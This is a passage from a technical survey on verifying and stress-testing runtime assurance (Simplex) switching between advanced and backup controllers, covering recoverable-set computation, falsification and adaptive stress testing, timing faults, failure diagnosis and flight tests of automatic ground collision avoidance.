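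This version of the framework leaves out the return switch. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues add one and apply the framework to drones. Their safety rule requires M to be true whenever the monitor returns control, a check that the barrier-based Simplex design for microgrids lacked. The rule doesn't require any time to pass before the next forward switch, so a chattering system can satisfy it. A separate recovery rule establishes only that some run of the backup makes M true again, so other runs may never do so.

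### Computing the switch from a requirement

Users of the NASA framework have to find M and G themselves. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for computing the switching logic from models of the plant and the backup, together with a requirement that may include deadlines.

One of their case studies has two connected water tanks. Neither level may exceed 0.8 m, and if the level in the second tank falls below 0.12 m, it must reach 0.3 m within 30 time units. A set of permitted water levels cannot express this, because a level of 0.1 m may be fine when the countdown starts and hopeless when it is nearly over. The method therefore makes the countdown part of the state:

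1. It translates the requirement into an automaton, a simple state machine with a clock, which enters a bad state if the plant breaks the requirement.
2. It computes all states that the plant, the backup and the automaton can reach together from a starting region. If the computation stops finding new states and none of them is bad, these states form the claimed recoverable set.
3. In every cycle, the monitor computes all states to which the advanced controller's command could lead. It permits the command only if they all lie in the set.
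4. If some lie outside, the system tries to prove that the backup could recover from them as well. If it succeeds, it adds them to the set permanently. Otherwise it can search for a patch, a short series of commands that leads back into the set. If that also fails, the backup takes over.

The result guarantees that the requirement is met with any advanced controller, provided the plant follows the model. Black-Box Simplex also moves proofs to runtime, but it checks a new plan in every cycle instead of building up a set.

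The analysis can expose a faulty backup. In a small example from the paper, a quantity x must stay between −3 and 8. The backup turns x downward if x is between 0 and 5, but if x is already rising at 6, the backup lets it rise past 8. The method therefore fails to add 6 to the recoverable set, and it patches the backup with two "down" commands.

Maderbacher and colleagues criticize many Simplex papers for assuming a verified backup and a correct switch. Both are hard to produce, even when the programs are short, because the plant's motion is hard to analyze. No algorithm can compute the reachable states of every such system exactly. Practical methods overestimate the set of reachable states, and the errors can build up until the computation no longer converges, even if the backup is safe.

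In the water-tank study, Maderbacher and colleagues tried three advanced controllers. One never let any water in, and the backup took over at the last moment it could still meet the deadline. Another kept the inflow high, and once the tanks were nearly full, the system switched rapidly between that controller and the backup. The system was provably correct despite this chattering, because the requirement did not limit switching.

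The other case study simulates a racing car on models of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The car must stay on the track and leave the curbs within 2 time units of entering them. The first lap needed many runtime proofs, but later laps needed only about 40 each. On a desktop computer, computing the initial set took about 20 minutes, a runtime proof took less than a second, and an ordinary switching decision took about 10 milliseconds. Repairing the backup was much slower. Ten laps with repair took 4 hours for Spielberg and 18 for Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing the repairs in simulation before deployment.

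Each runtime proof covers a small region around the new state. Making this region four times as wide reduced successful extensions over 7.5 laps from 2,945 to 803, but raised backup interventions from 123 to 268 because more proofs failed. Jäger and colleagues warn that runtime proofs may miss their deadlines on embedded computers. In Maderbacher and colleagues' design, the backup can take over while a proof finishes, so a slow proof reduces performance but not safety.

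The car model is a more serious limitation. It allows the speed to change instantly, so when the backup ends by stopping the car, the modeled car has no stopping distance. A proof for this model may therefore count a state as recoverable even though a real car in that state would leave the track.

### What the proofs take as given

Testers should vary what the plant model's equations fix or leave out, such as grip, load, brake strength and actuator delay. They need the real machine or a simulator that includes effects the proof omits, because the physical robot that Jäger and colleagues tested failed in ways that simulations of the proof's own equations did not show.

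**Bounds on disturbances.** In one of NASA's drone examples, a fixed-wing aircraft flies freely inside a circle. If it leaves the circle, the backup turns it counterclockwise until it faces the center, then flies it straight back. The circle needs a surrounding band as wide as the distance flown in one sampling interval plus the diameter of the turn. At 28 m/s, with half a second between checks and a turning radius of 140 m, that is 294 m. The model doesn't include wind. In the worst case, the aircraft turns for about 16 seconds before it starts to come back, and in that time a steady outward wind of 5 m/s would push it about 80 m beyond the band. Testers should vary the strength, direction and timing of disturbances, and raise their strength past the assumed bound to find how much margin remains.

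**State estimates.** Both methods assume that the monitor knows the plant's state. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out that separating the controllers does not make them independent, because they may share sensors, power, processors and communication links. If glare blinds a camera that the advanced controller and the monitor share, the controller misses the obstacle and the monitor doesn't catch the mistake. Tests therefore have to include biased, frozen, outdated and missing readings from the shared sensors. Some of the errors should be small enough to look plausible, since checking that a compass heading is between 0 and 360 degrees won't catch a 20-degree error.

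The NASA rule allows for the time the monitor takes to notice a problem, but it assumes that the backup then acts at once, which did not happen in SOTER's crashes. If the advanced controller and the backup share a processor, the advanced controller could delay the backup by using too much computing time, even without issuing a dangerous command. Testers should overload the processor, delay messages and measure the time from the sensor reading to the backup's first physical effect.

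**Code that matches the model.** The proofs concern a mathematical description of the monitor, which programmers still have to turn into code. An example from NASA's second paper shows how this can go wrong. One drone must stay more than a distance D behind another. The follower can be faster by up to ΔV and brakes at A. It may close in for τ seconds before it starts to brake, so at the last check the gap must be at least

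D + ΔV·τ + ΔV²/(2A)

The condition printed in the paper simplifies to D + ΔV²/(2A) − Aτ²/2, so it requires a smaller gap when the monitor checks less often. If D is 10 m, ΔV is 10 m/s, A is 2 m/s² and τ is one second, the drones need a gap of 45 m, but the printed condition accepts 34 m, at which they could collide. The machine-checked files may contain the right condition, but a programmer who worked from the paper would build a monitor that switches too late. Testers can look for such errors by running the deployed monitor and the verified model on the same states and comparing their decisions, especially close to the threshold.

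### What aviation guidance asks for

The main standard for runtime assurance in drones is ASTM International's F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), offered best practices for design and testing. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), defines an architecture with mandatory requirements for each component. ASTM still listed it as active in March 2026, and no revision appears to be under way. The responsible subcommittee did begin revising a related standard on drone software a year earlier, according to ASTM's *Revision of F3201-24 Standard Practice for Ensuring Dependability of Software* (2025).

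In January 2023, NASA published *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), which makes preliminary, non-binding recommendations for civil aviation. The recommendations are meant to inform regulators and standards bodies.

| Subject | ASTM's requirements | Brat and Pai's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Detects behavior that will take the aircraft out of its safe state | Detects an impending violation in time for the backup to preserve safety |
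| Switch | Causes no harmful transients and always passes on exactly one controller's output | Does not make the system unstable |
| Backup | Has its output ready when the monitor selects it and keeps the aircraft within set bounds | Is correct and safe from any viable state in which the monitor may call it; designers must verify this |
| Operating conditions | Designers determine where both the monitor and the backup work, and use the system only there | Designers verify that the assumed conditions match the real ones |

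ASTM also requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery, which would cover both the two-period delay and slow brakes. It only recommends that they prevent chattering, saying they "should" prevent frequent switching rather than using "shall", which marks a requirement. The standard's description of a normal recovery also uses the same threshold for switching in both directions, which caused chattering in the car-following example.

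Neither document prescribes a test program. Brat and Pai leave the choice of techniques to applicants and regulators. ASTM leaves verification to "acceptable engineering practices" and excludes the integration of hardware and software from its scope. Its requirements do not specify the number of test handovers, the starting states or a minimum recovery margin, so two manufacturers could comply after very different amounts of testing.

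The documents also differ on assuring the advanced controller. ASTM presents runtime assurance as a way to use functions that have not gone through the usual aviation assurance process. Brat and Pai maintain that the advanced controller must still be assured, even when the switch is trusted, because the parts may interact in hazardous ways once combined.

### What a proof saves the testers

No finite number of tests can rule out a rare late switch. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one handover in a million is late, testers would need about three million handovers with none late. At the rate of critical handovers in SOTER's stress test, that would take about 250 years. Running many simulations in parallel would shorten this, but a fault like SOTER's shows up only if the simulations reproduce the timing of the real computer.

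A proof covers all of these cases at once if its assumptions hold. For the vehicle in front of the wall, instead of trying every neural network or pattern of acceleration, testers can check that the vehicle never accelerates at more than 4 m/s², that its brakes can decelerate it at 4 m/s² or more, that the monitor reads the position and speed correctly at least once a second, and that the backup acts when called. They can test the backup where it has the least room to stop by starting it 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s.

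Zheng and colleagues recommend using formal constraints to choose tests and test failures to correct the model. For example, if the vehicle passes the line in a test on the 5% slope, the designers can add the slope to the equations. The monitor then has to switch at 26 m instead of 32 m, and the designers can prove the corrected version safe.

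## Searching for switching failures

Engineers who have proved a switch correct know which assumptions to test, but not which combination of speed, grip, delay and sensor error will make the real system fail. Trying combinations at random takes a long time because switching failures are rare. Falsification, an automated search for a run of the system that breaks a stated requirement, is usually faster because it uses the result of each run to choose the next.

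### How falsification works

The search needs five things:

- inputs that testers can vary within set ranges, such as the starting speed, the wind or the commands of another driver
- a simulator that computes what the system does with those inputs
- a requirement that a program can check
- a score that falls as a run comes closer to breaking the requirement and is negative if the run breaks it
- an optimizer, a program that compares the scores so far and proposes inputs that might score lower

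*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) explains the method with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The inputs are seven throttle settings and three brake settings spread over 50 seconds, so the optimizer chooses ten numbers for each run. The score is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds. With full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards, the car peaks at 119.6 in that time and scores 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and scores −0.2, which is a violation. A pass-or-fail result would be the same for the 119.6 run and for one in which the car never moved, but the optimizer can use the score to identify which run is closer to failing.

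Requirements can also combine conditions over time. A condition that must always hold is scored by its lowest value during the run, and one that must hold at some point is scored by its highest. When two conditions must both hold, the lower score counts. In *Application of Falsification Methods on the UxAS System*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) used such rules to test drone mission software. A drone that entered a forbidden zone had to leave it within a set time, and the search found a run that broke the specification. A requirement that the backup return control within a time limit has the same form.

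Most optimizers work only with numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model as the optimizer and also gave it the names of the inputs and outputs, along with the output values at the moment that determined the score. On a standard set of benchmarks, it needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools for 14 of 21 requirements. For six of them, it typically found a violation in the first simulation. Knowing that an input is called "throttle" makes full throttle an obvious first guess. The advantage may be smaller for a switching fault that depends on a delay of a few hundredths of a second.

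*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three aims of safety validation: falsification, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

### Why distance to collision is a poor score

A vehicle's smallest distance to an obstacle is a poor score for finding switching failures, although it is the obvious choice. In most runs the monitor never switches to the backup, so the score measures ordinary driving. An optimizer may lower the score by making another car hit the test car from behind, which no switch could have prevented.

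Distance has the same weakness as time to collision, because it ranks a slow car close to an obstacle as nearer to failure than a fast car that can no longer stop.

Finally, the score does not identify the faulty component. The example car collided when the threshold was 40 m and when the road was wet. These collisions had different causes, but both runs score exactly zero if the simulator stops at impact.

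### A score for each defect

Testers can instead score the handover. Let b be the moment the backup begins to act on the plant, e the moment the plant leaves the recoverable set, and r the moment the monitor returns control. If a run contains several handovers, the run gets the score of the worst one. Every score in the table is negative if the run fails.

| Defect | Score | What testers need |
|---|---|---|
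| Handover from an unrecoverable state | Smallest m(x(b)) | The exact state and the recoverable set |
| Late switch, in seconds | Smallest e − b | The same, and a replay with the handover blocked |
| Chattering | N_max − largest N(t, t + w) | A log of switches and a limit N_max for any window of w seconds |
| Stalled recovery | B_max − longest (r − b) | A log of switches and a time limit B_max |

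Here m(x(b)) is the recovery margin in the state x(b) at time b, and N(t, t + w) is the number of switches in both directions between t and t + w. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, lists similar conditions for safe switching: a justified recoverable region, enough lead time to allow for delays, and return rules that preserve safety without excessive switching.

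Testers should calculate the recovery margin from the simulator's exact state, because the monitor's state estimate may have caused the failure. They should also calculate it for both the claimed and the true recoverable set, to distinguish a late switch from an error in the claimed set.

A run without a handover has no margin at handover, so testers can use the smallest margin at any time in the run instead. This guides the search toward the edge of the set and exposes a monitor that never reacts. It does not suit designs such as gatekeeper, which deliberately let the plant pass through states from which the backup would fail.

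**Delay.** The car with the 40 m threshold leaves the recoverable set 0.22 seconds after the last passed check, but its brakes don't act until 0.5 seconds after that check. Its score is 0.22 − 0.5 = −0.28 seconds, so the designers have to make up 0.28 seconds. If a handover is on time, the plant never leaves the set, so testers have to replay the run without the handover to find out when it would have left.

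**Chattering.** If the designers allow two switches per second, the following car that switched ten times a second scores −8. This score changes only in whole steps, so small changes to the inputs often don't affect it. Testers can give the optimizer more guidance by also recording the shortest time between a return switch and the next forward switch.

**Stalled recovery.** On its smallest circle, Jäger and colleagues' physical robot exceeded the 3.5-second recovery limit by an average of 9.2 seconds, for a score of −9.2 seconds. A run has to last longer than the limit, and a recovery still unfinished when the run ends is timed up to that point.

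#### If the recoverable set is unknown

Only the two scores for handover timing require the recoverable set. If testers do not know it, they can save the state at each handover, simulate the backup from there, and use the smallest distance to a safety violation in place of the margin. The simulator should let the car drive through the obstacle so that worse failures get lower scores. For example, if the handover happens 29.6 m from the obstacle at 21.5 m/s, the car stops 8.9 m past the front of the obstacle, which matches the margin from the formula.

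The simulation has to continue until the plant is permanently safe, as in Mehmood and colleagues' monitor, but testers have more time and can use a more detailed model.

The claimed recoverable set is a cheaper substitute. It reveals late switches without extra simulations, but it cannot reveal errors in the set itself.

### Searching in two stages

A single search would have to find a weakness in the backup and a way for the whole system to reach it. Testers can divide the work:

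1. Choose starting states on the edge of the claimed recoverable set and just inside it. Include the backup's memory and conditions such as grip, load and wind.
2. Run the backup alone from these states, and let the optimizer look for the lowest safety score.
3. Save every state from which the backup fails, together with the conditions, and map how far the faulty region extends inward.
4. Start the full system in an ordinary state well inside the set, under the saved conditions.
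5. Search for commands, disturbances, sensor errors and delays that bring the plant close to a saved state at the moment of handover.
6. If the plant reaches the faulty region, let the backup continue and check whether it breaks the requirement. Save the run for diagnosis.
7. If no run reaches the region, keep the state on a list of unresolved faults. It may be unreachable, or the search may have been too weak.

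The first three steps need only short simulations, without an advanced controller. The later steps show whether a fault matters in operation. The optimizer in step 5 needs a measure of closeness, which is hard to define for a state that mixes speeds, angles and altitudes. Testers can instead simulate the backup from each handover state and use the resulting safety score.

Researchers have often applied the first stage to a simulated F-16 whose autopilot must avoid the ground, a task that a runtime assurance system gives to its backup. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) varies the aircraft's altitude, roll, pitch and rates of rotation, starting at around 1,500 feet with the nose about 36 degrees down. The autopilot published with the model cannot keep the aircraft safe over the full intended range of starting states. But these tests do not show whether a monitor would ever hand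 control to the autopilot in the states where the autopilot fails.

Whether a search finds a failure also depends on the tool. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that most tools in a 2024 competition found no violation in the F-16 benchmark, but one of the paper's own methods found one. An unsuccessful search with one tool is therefore weak evidence that the backup works.

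For simpler plants, testers can check a few well-chosen states. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) describes a small laboratory helicopter with a claimed set bounded by flat surfaces. The researchers simulated the backup from each of its corners. These tests are informative because the model was linear, so if suitable commands exist at all corners, a mixture of them works at any state in between. With a nonlinear plant, the backup may succeed at every corner and fail between them.

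*ROBOGATE* (2026) uses two rounds of simulation to find where learned robot controllers begin to fail, focusing its sampling on the boundary between success and failure. Its method of sorting conditions into bins scales to eight or more variables. This would help with step 3, but the search with the full system would still be necessary.

### Choosing the advanced controller for the test

Testers can run the search with the real advanced controller, a worst-case controller or a perturbed version of the real one.

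The real controller produces the failures most likely to occur in use. But a good controller rarely approaches the edge of the recoverable set, so the search may exercise the switch only a few times. The results also apply only to the version tested, so they lose much of their value when developers retrain the controller.

A worst-case controller tests whether safety is independent of the advanced controller. The optimizer can choose its commands, within the limits assumed in the proof. The timing of a bad command can matter as much as its size. With the 40 m threshold, a car that holds 20 m/s has a final margin of −3.3 m. If it begins to accelerate at 3 m/s² just after the last check it passes, the margin is −8.9 m.

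The worst commands also depend on the defect being tested for. To provoke chattering, the advanced controller should head back to the boundary as soon as it regains control. In the helicopter tests, the advanced controller applied a motor command that would normally cause a crash. The monitor detected this, switched to the backup and later returned control. The system also passed a separate test in which the controller stopped producing output.

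A failure found with a worst-case controller shows that a proof or its assumptions are wrong, even if the real controller would never behave that way. Testing a perturbed controller, which is the real controller with plausible errors added, helps to judge how much such failures matter in practice. These errors can include a late command, an outdated camera image or a missed obstacle. If testers can estimate how likely each error is, they can search for the most probable failure instead of the most extreme one.

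### Adaptive stress testing

Ordinary falsification accepts any violation, however unlikely. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that a failure is almost always reachable if the surroundings are hostile enough, such as when an oncoming car swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. Their method looks for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure.

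A learning program controls the disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise or other drivers. It receives this reward R:

- R = R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure
- R = −d if the run ends without one, where d is a measure of how far the system was from failing
- R = log p(x) at every other step, where p(x) is the likelihood of the disturbance x at that step

Adding log-likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so a sequence of likely disturbances gets a higher reward than a sequence of unlikely ones. The bonus must be large enough that any failure gets a higher reward than any safe run. Once the program has found a failure, it can increase its reward only by finding a more likely one.

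Suppose a car fails if the errors in its distance sensor add up to 4 m over four cycles, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m. Apart from a constant, log p(x) for an error of x meters is −x²/2. One error of 4 m and three of zero sum to −8, while four errors of 1 m sum to −2. The second sequence is about 400 (e⁶) times as likely, so the program ranks it higher.

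Lee and colleagues let testers define what counts as a failure. To test a Simplex switch, testers can define failure as a handover with a negative margin and use that margin as d. The method also doesn't require access to the simulator's internal state. The program can choose the random number generator's seeds, which determine all random events in the run. Reusing the seeds reproduces the failure.

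In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) note that adaptive stress testing needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and may get stuck on a failure that is not the most likely one. They also observe that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. This bound applies to each failure sequence separately but not to the total probability of failure, because a system may have many unlikely ways to fail whose probabilities add up to more than the bound.

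#### Tests of aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It was being developed to replace TCAS, the system then in use. ACAS X is not a Simplex architecture, since the pilot keeps control, but its designers also had to decide how late the system should intervene.

The researchers counted a near mid-air collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to conflict and then searched each encounter for the worst outcome, so the 18% is not an accident rate.

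Several failures resulted from the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond. In one encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the delay, so the pilot who had been told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. A correct instruction can thus become wrong before it takes effect. The same can happen to a backup's maneuver if the backup plans it from the state at the moment the monitor decides to switch.

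With three aircraft, the search found cases in which all three received the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. This problem arises because the aircraft coordinate in pairs. The developers already knew of it and were working on it.

#### Comparing two systems

Lee and colleagues also developed a differential version, which looks for runs in which one system fails and another does not. Two simulators receive the same random seeds, and the program earns

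R_E if system 1 fails, or −d₁ if it does not
−R_E if system 2 fails, or +d₂ if it does not

plus the log-likelihoods of both runs.

The first search covered 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 runs from 10 starting encounters ended in a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. In a second search with the roles reversed, 39 runs from 22 starting encounters ended in a near collision only with TCAS. These figures do not measure how much safer ACAS X is, because each search targeted one system's weaknesses. Large sets of ordinary simulations are better evidence, and in those simulations, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17 to 54%.

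ACAS X warned later than TCAS, which reduced unnecessary alerts but sometimes left too little time when an aircraft was climbing or descending fast. Some TCAS failures resembled chattering. In one, TCAS reversed its instructions and the pilots responded late, so the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before nearly colliding.

Designers of a Simplex system could use the differential search to compare an old monitor with a new one, or the complete system with the advanced controller alone. A run in which only the complete system fails would show that the switch caused the accident.

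#### Recent uses

The method has since spread to other vehicles. NASA's AdaStress tool uses it and, according to NASA's *AI Verification Tools*, can find previously unknown failure conditions. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a program to steer several ships into the path of another ship that had automatic collision avoidance. Parts of their simulator were closed software that hid its internal state, so they gave the program a memory of its earlier observations.

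The trained program worked in different traffic situations, and the researchers could also adapt it to work against another version of the collision-avoidance system. That would be useful for Simplex, whose designers may change the monitor or the backup many times. However, the ship tests do not cover a handover between controllers. The F-16 benchmark is closer to runtime assurance, but it tests the recovery maneuver, not the decision to begin it.

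### A test harness for switching logic

A search needs software that runs the complete system and records what happens. *RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) provides this for runtime assurance. Users define the vehicle, the unsafe states, both controllers and the starting conditions. They supply the monitor as a single function that reads the current state and selects a controller, so they can test several monitors in the same scenario by swapping that function.

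RTAEval reports:

- the shortest, longest and average time the monitor took to decide
- the distance to unsafe states and to other vehicles
- the time to collision if nobody changes course
- the share of time each controller was in charge
- the number of switches

These measures do not include the recovery margin or the length of individual recoveries. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that evaluations also report false alarms and the success of both the task and the recovery. The share of time under backup control can mislead on its own, since a backup that runs half the time may have taken over once or a hundred times. But RTAEval stores the states and the active controller throughout the run, so testers can calculate the missing scores afterwards. To search for worse scenarios, they have to add an optimizer, because the harness runs only those its users define.

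A more serious gap is that RTAEval's simulator waits for the monitor's decision before it moves the aircraft, so a monitor that would be far too slow on a real vehicle can perform perfectly in the test. In a scenario with ten aircraft, a monitor that computed all reachable states took 114 milliseconds per decision on average, more than twice the simulation's time step of 50 milliseconds. RTAEval does record this time.

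### Injecting timing faults

Testers can expose such problems by deliberately delaying the monitor or the backup. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the classical Simplex design's guarantee holds only if both run in every control cycle. SOTER's 34 crashes happened because the backup did not run in every cycle.

*Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* describes two ways to inject timing faults into a controller with a 50-millisecond cycle. In one test, an extra program occupied the connection to the motors for longer than intended, which blocked the next command. In the other, a program with the same priority as the monitor and the backup ran for longer than its declared maximum. The operating system gave these programs turns of one millisecond each. If the monitor and the backup together needed 30 milliseconds of computing time, one program that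 never finished would make them take about 60 milliseconds, too long for the cycle.

The paper's comparison lists both faults as unsafe for a Simplex system that runs on a single computer without further protection. Running the monitor and the backup on a separate computer would solve the problem. The researchers instead used a timer that restarts the computer if no command arrives in time. A restart took up to 250 milliseconds, or five cycles, so they made the claimed recoverable set small enough to allow for this delay. The system stayed safe in their tests.

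The faults were injected in random cycles. Most random delays do no harm because the plant is far from the edge of the set when they occur. To find dangerous delays, testers should make each delay's timing and length inputs to the search, which can then place delays at the forward switch. Suppose the example car's monitor switches at 49 m, just above the required 48.9 m. If the backup misses a single run at that moment, braking starts 0.1 seconds later and the car hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s (22 km/h).

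The delay a system tolerates also depends on the task. *Delay-Certified Readiness Barriers for Overactuated Multirotor Allocation Without Lipschitz Constants* (2026) compares safety filters for drones with delays of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 milliseconds, each with four levels of random variation. On one mission, a filter that ignored the delay failed only at 40 milliseconds, but on a harder mission it failed at 5 milliseconds and above. A filter designed for the delay passed all 200 runs. Engineers who tested only the easier mission would have greatly overestimated the delay the first filter could tolerate.

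### Diagnosing a failed run

Once the search has found a failure, testers can replay the run with one change at a time and see which change removes it:

1. Repeat the run unchanged, with the same random seeds and the same timing, to confirm that it fails again.
2. Give the monitor the exact state from the simulator instead of its estimate.
3. Set every delay to the value the designers assumed, and then to zero.
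4. Replace the backup with a stronger one.
5. Make the monitor switch earlier, in growing steps, until the plant recovers.

The example car's monitor switches at 49 m, its designers assumed a delay of 0.5 seconds, and its advanced controller accelerates until the brakes act. One of three faults could occur: the backup starts 0.3 seconds late, worn brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 6, or the sensor overstates the gap by 6 m. The table gives the distance left when the car stops. A negative number is how much more distance the car needed to stop in time.

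| Replay | Late backup | Worn brakes | Sensor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −9.8 m | −19.2 m | −5.9 m |
| Exact state | −9.8 m | −19.2 m | +0.1 m |
| Delay as designed | +0.1 m | −19.2 m | −5.9 m |
| No delay | +15.7 m | −1.0 m | +9.7 m |
| Backup that brakes at 9 m/s² | +4.2 m | +12.9 m | +6.9 m |
| Switch 25 m earlier | +15.2 m | +5.8 m | +19.1 m |

Switching earlier and braking harder prevent all three collisions, so they are possible repairs but do not identify the fault. Removing the delay completely also prevents the collision caused by the sensor, even though the timing was correct in that case. Testers learn more by setting one quantity at a time to the value the designers assumed. If neither the exact state nor the designed delay prevents the collision, they should examine the backup and the claimed recoverable set.

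*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) applies the same idea to an aircraft that estimates its position from camera images. The researchers searched for failed landings with and without the camera-based estimates. The search without them showed how much error the landing controller could tolerate, which the researchers could compare with the camera system's errors.

A replay can also differ from the original in unintended ways. If the advanced controller also receives the exact state, it may choose another route and never approach the obstacle. Testers should give the exact state only to the monitor and start the change from a state saved shortly before the handover.

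Lee and colleagues found that near collisions rarely had a single cause. If a car has both a sensor error and a backup that acts late, correcting only one may still leave the car unable to stop, so testers also have to try corrections in pairs. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024) automates part of this work. In one case study, its method searches for the control actions that determine whether a simulated F-16 recovers from a critical position near the ground.

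## Switching faults found in flight testing

A flight test exposes the switch to real engines, actuators and wind, but it allows far fewer runs than a search in simulation. The US Air Force has flown several tests of automatic ground collision avoidance, which takes control from a pilot who is about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot acts as the advanced controller, and the backup is a preprogrammed escape maneuver.

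### The F-16's last-moment recovery

Accidents of this kind had become the leading cause of death in fighter aircraft. The F-16 has carried an automatic system against them since 2014. Gahan (2019), in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*, describes how it works:

1. About 12 times a second, the system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. The aircraft would roll until its wings are level and then pull up at 5 g.
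2. It compares this path with a stored map of terrain heights. The area it checks depends on whether the aircraft is flying level, turning or diving.
3. If the path would meet the terrain, the system takes control. The prediction uses a simplified model of the aircraft, so the designers added half a second to allow for its errors.
4. The system holds the pull until the aircraft is climbing steeply enough to clear the terrain.

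The monitor therefore predicts the backup's path and not the pilot's.

How late the recovery can begin depends on the dive. At constant speed v, an aircraft that dives at angle γ and pulls up at n g loses a height of

(v²/g) · ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

before it levels out. For a 30-degree dive at 200 m/s and a 5 g pull, this is about 134 m. The aircraft also descends 100 m for every second it spends waiting or rolling upright. If its wings are already level, the last moment to begin the recovery is 134 m above flat ground.

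#### Why the switch comes so late

Trombetta (2016), in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, lists three requirements from the Air Force Research Laboratory, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the aircraft or the pilot.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Preventing the crash is the lowest-priority requirement. Trombetta acknowledges that an aircraft could therefore hit the ground without the system activating, if activation would violate either of the first two requirements.

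The second requirement delays the forward switch. Military pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and Gahan cites early developers of the system, who warned that pilots may turn it off if it bothers them too often. The C-17 transport has a system that only warns of terrain. According to Trombetta, its crew can set the minimum clearance to zero to avoid needless warnings, but this also silences the necessary ones.

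To find an acceptable moment for the switch, the F-16's developers measured the recovery margin in seconds. This available reaction time is how much longer the recovery could have been delayed and still succeeded. In flight tests, pilots rarely considered a recovery needless if this time was below 1.5 seconds, which corresponds to 150 m of height in the example dive. The system should therefore take over between 284 m and 134 m above the ground, since pilots may object to an earlier recovery and a later one fails.

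Systems that rely on the pilot need more time. Gahan notes that the warning system of the Navy's F/A-18 allows the pilot 1.3 seconds to respond. The Swedish Gripen fighter pulls up automatically 1.5 to 2.5 seconds after a warning to the pilot to do so.

#### The test record

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 system made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of flight testing, or about one every five minutes. The last flight crossed Death Valley and the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) announced that a test phase had ended with its 103rd flight. In *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, Skoog counted seven accidents and five deaths since the start of the project that such a system could have prevented.

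These totals count recoveries, not faults, so they can't show how often the system switched late or needlessly. The best evidence that the switch works comes from its record in service. Gahan credits the system with saving seven aircraft and eight lives between 2014 and 2018, and reports that its developers expected, based on the flight tests, that it would prevent 98% of such accidents.

### Several escape paths for a small drone

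Most aircraft cannot pull up as hard as a fighter, so a straight climb may not clear a mountain that a turn would avoid. NASA therefore gave a small research drone three escape paths: a straight climb, and a climbing turn to either side at 40 degrees of bank. The monitor lets the drone continue while at least one path is clear. When none is, the autopilot flies the one that was clear last. Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012) reports that in flights over mountains in May 2012, the software, which ran on a smartphone, consistently steered the drone away when it came too close.

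The weak point was the prediction of the escape paths. The commercial autopilot that flew the maneuvers used different control rules from those in the prediction. Gahan calls this mismatch a potentially large source of error. Wind is another, because the drone flies its escape paths at only 60 knots. At that speed, a quarter turn at 40 degrees of bank takes about 6 seconds and has a radius of 116 m. A 15-knot wind would push the drone 45 m off its predicted path in that time. According to Trombetta, NASA recommended including the wind in the prediction if it exceeds 15 to 30% of the aircraft's speed. To allow for the remaining uncertainty, the monitor checks a strip of terrain that widens along each path.

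The monitor can also make mistakes because its map is wrong. NASA found errors of hundreds of feet, and in some places more than a thousand, in an older set of terrain data. The drone used newer data, which NASA's engineers compressed to fit on the phone.

### Have ESCAPE

Trombetta's project, Have ESCAPE, adapted the multi-path design for transports and bombers. In August and September 2015, a Learjet with programmable flight controls stood in for these aircraft. The crew flew at about 15,000 feet, and the test equipment shifted the position reported to the computer so that the Learjet appeared to be among mountains. A "collision" meant that the aircraft's shifted path touched the mapped terrain.

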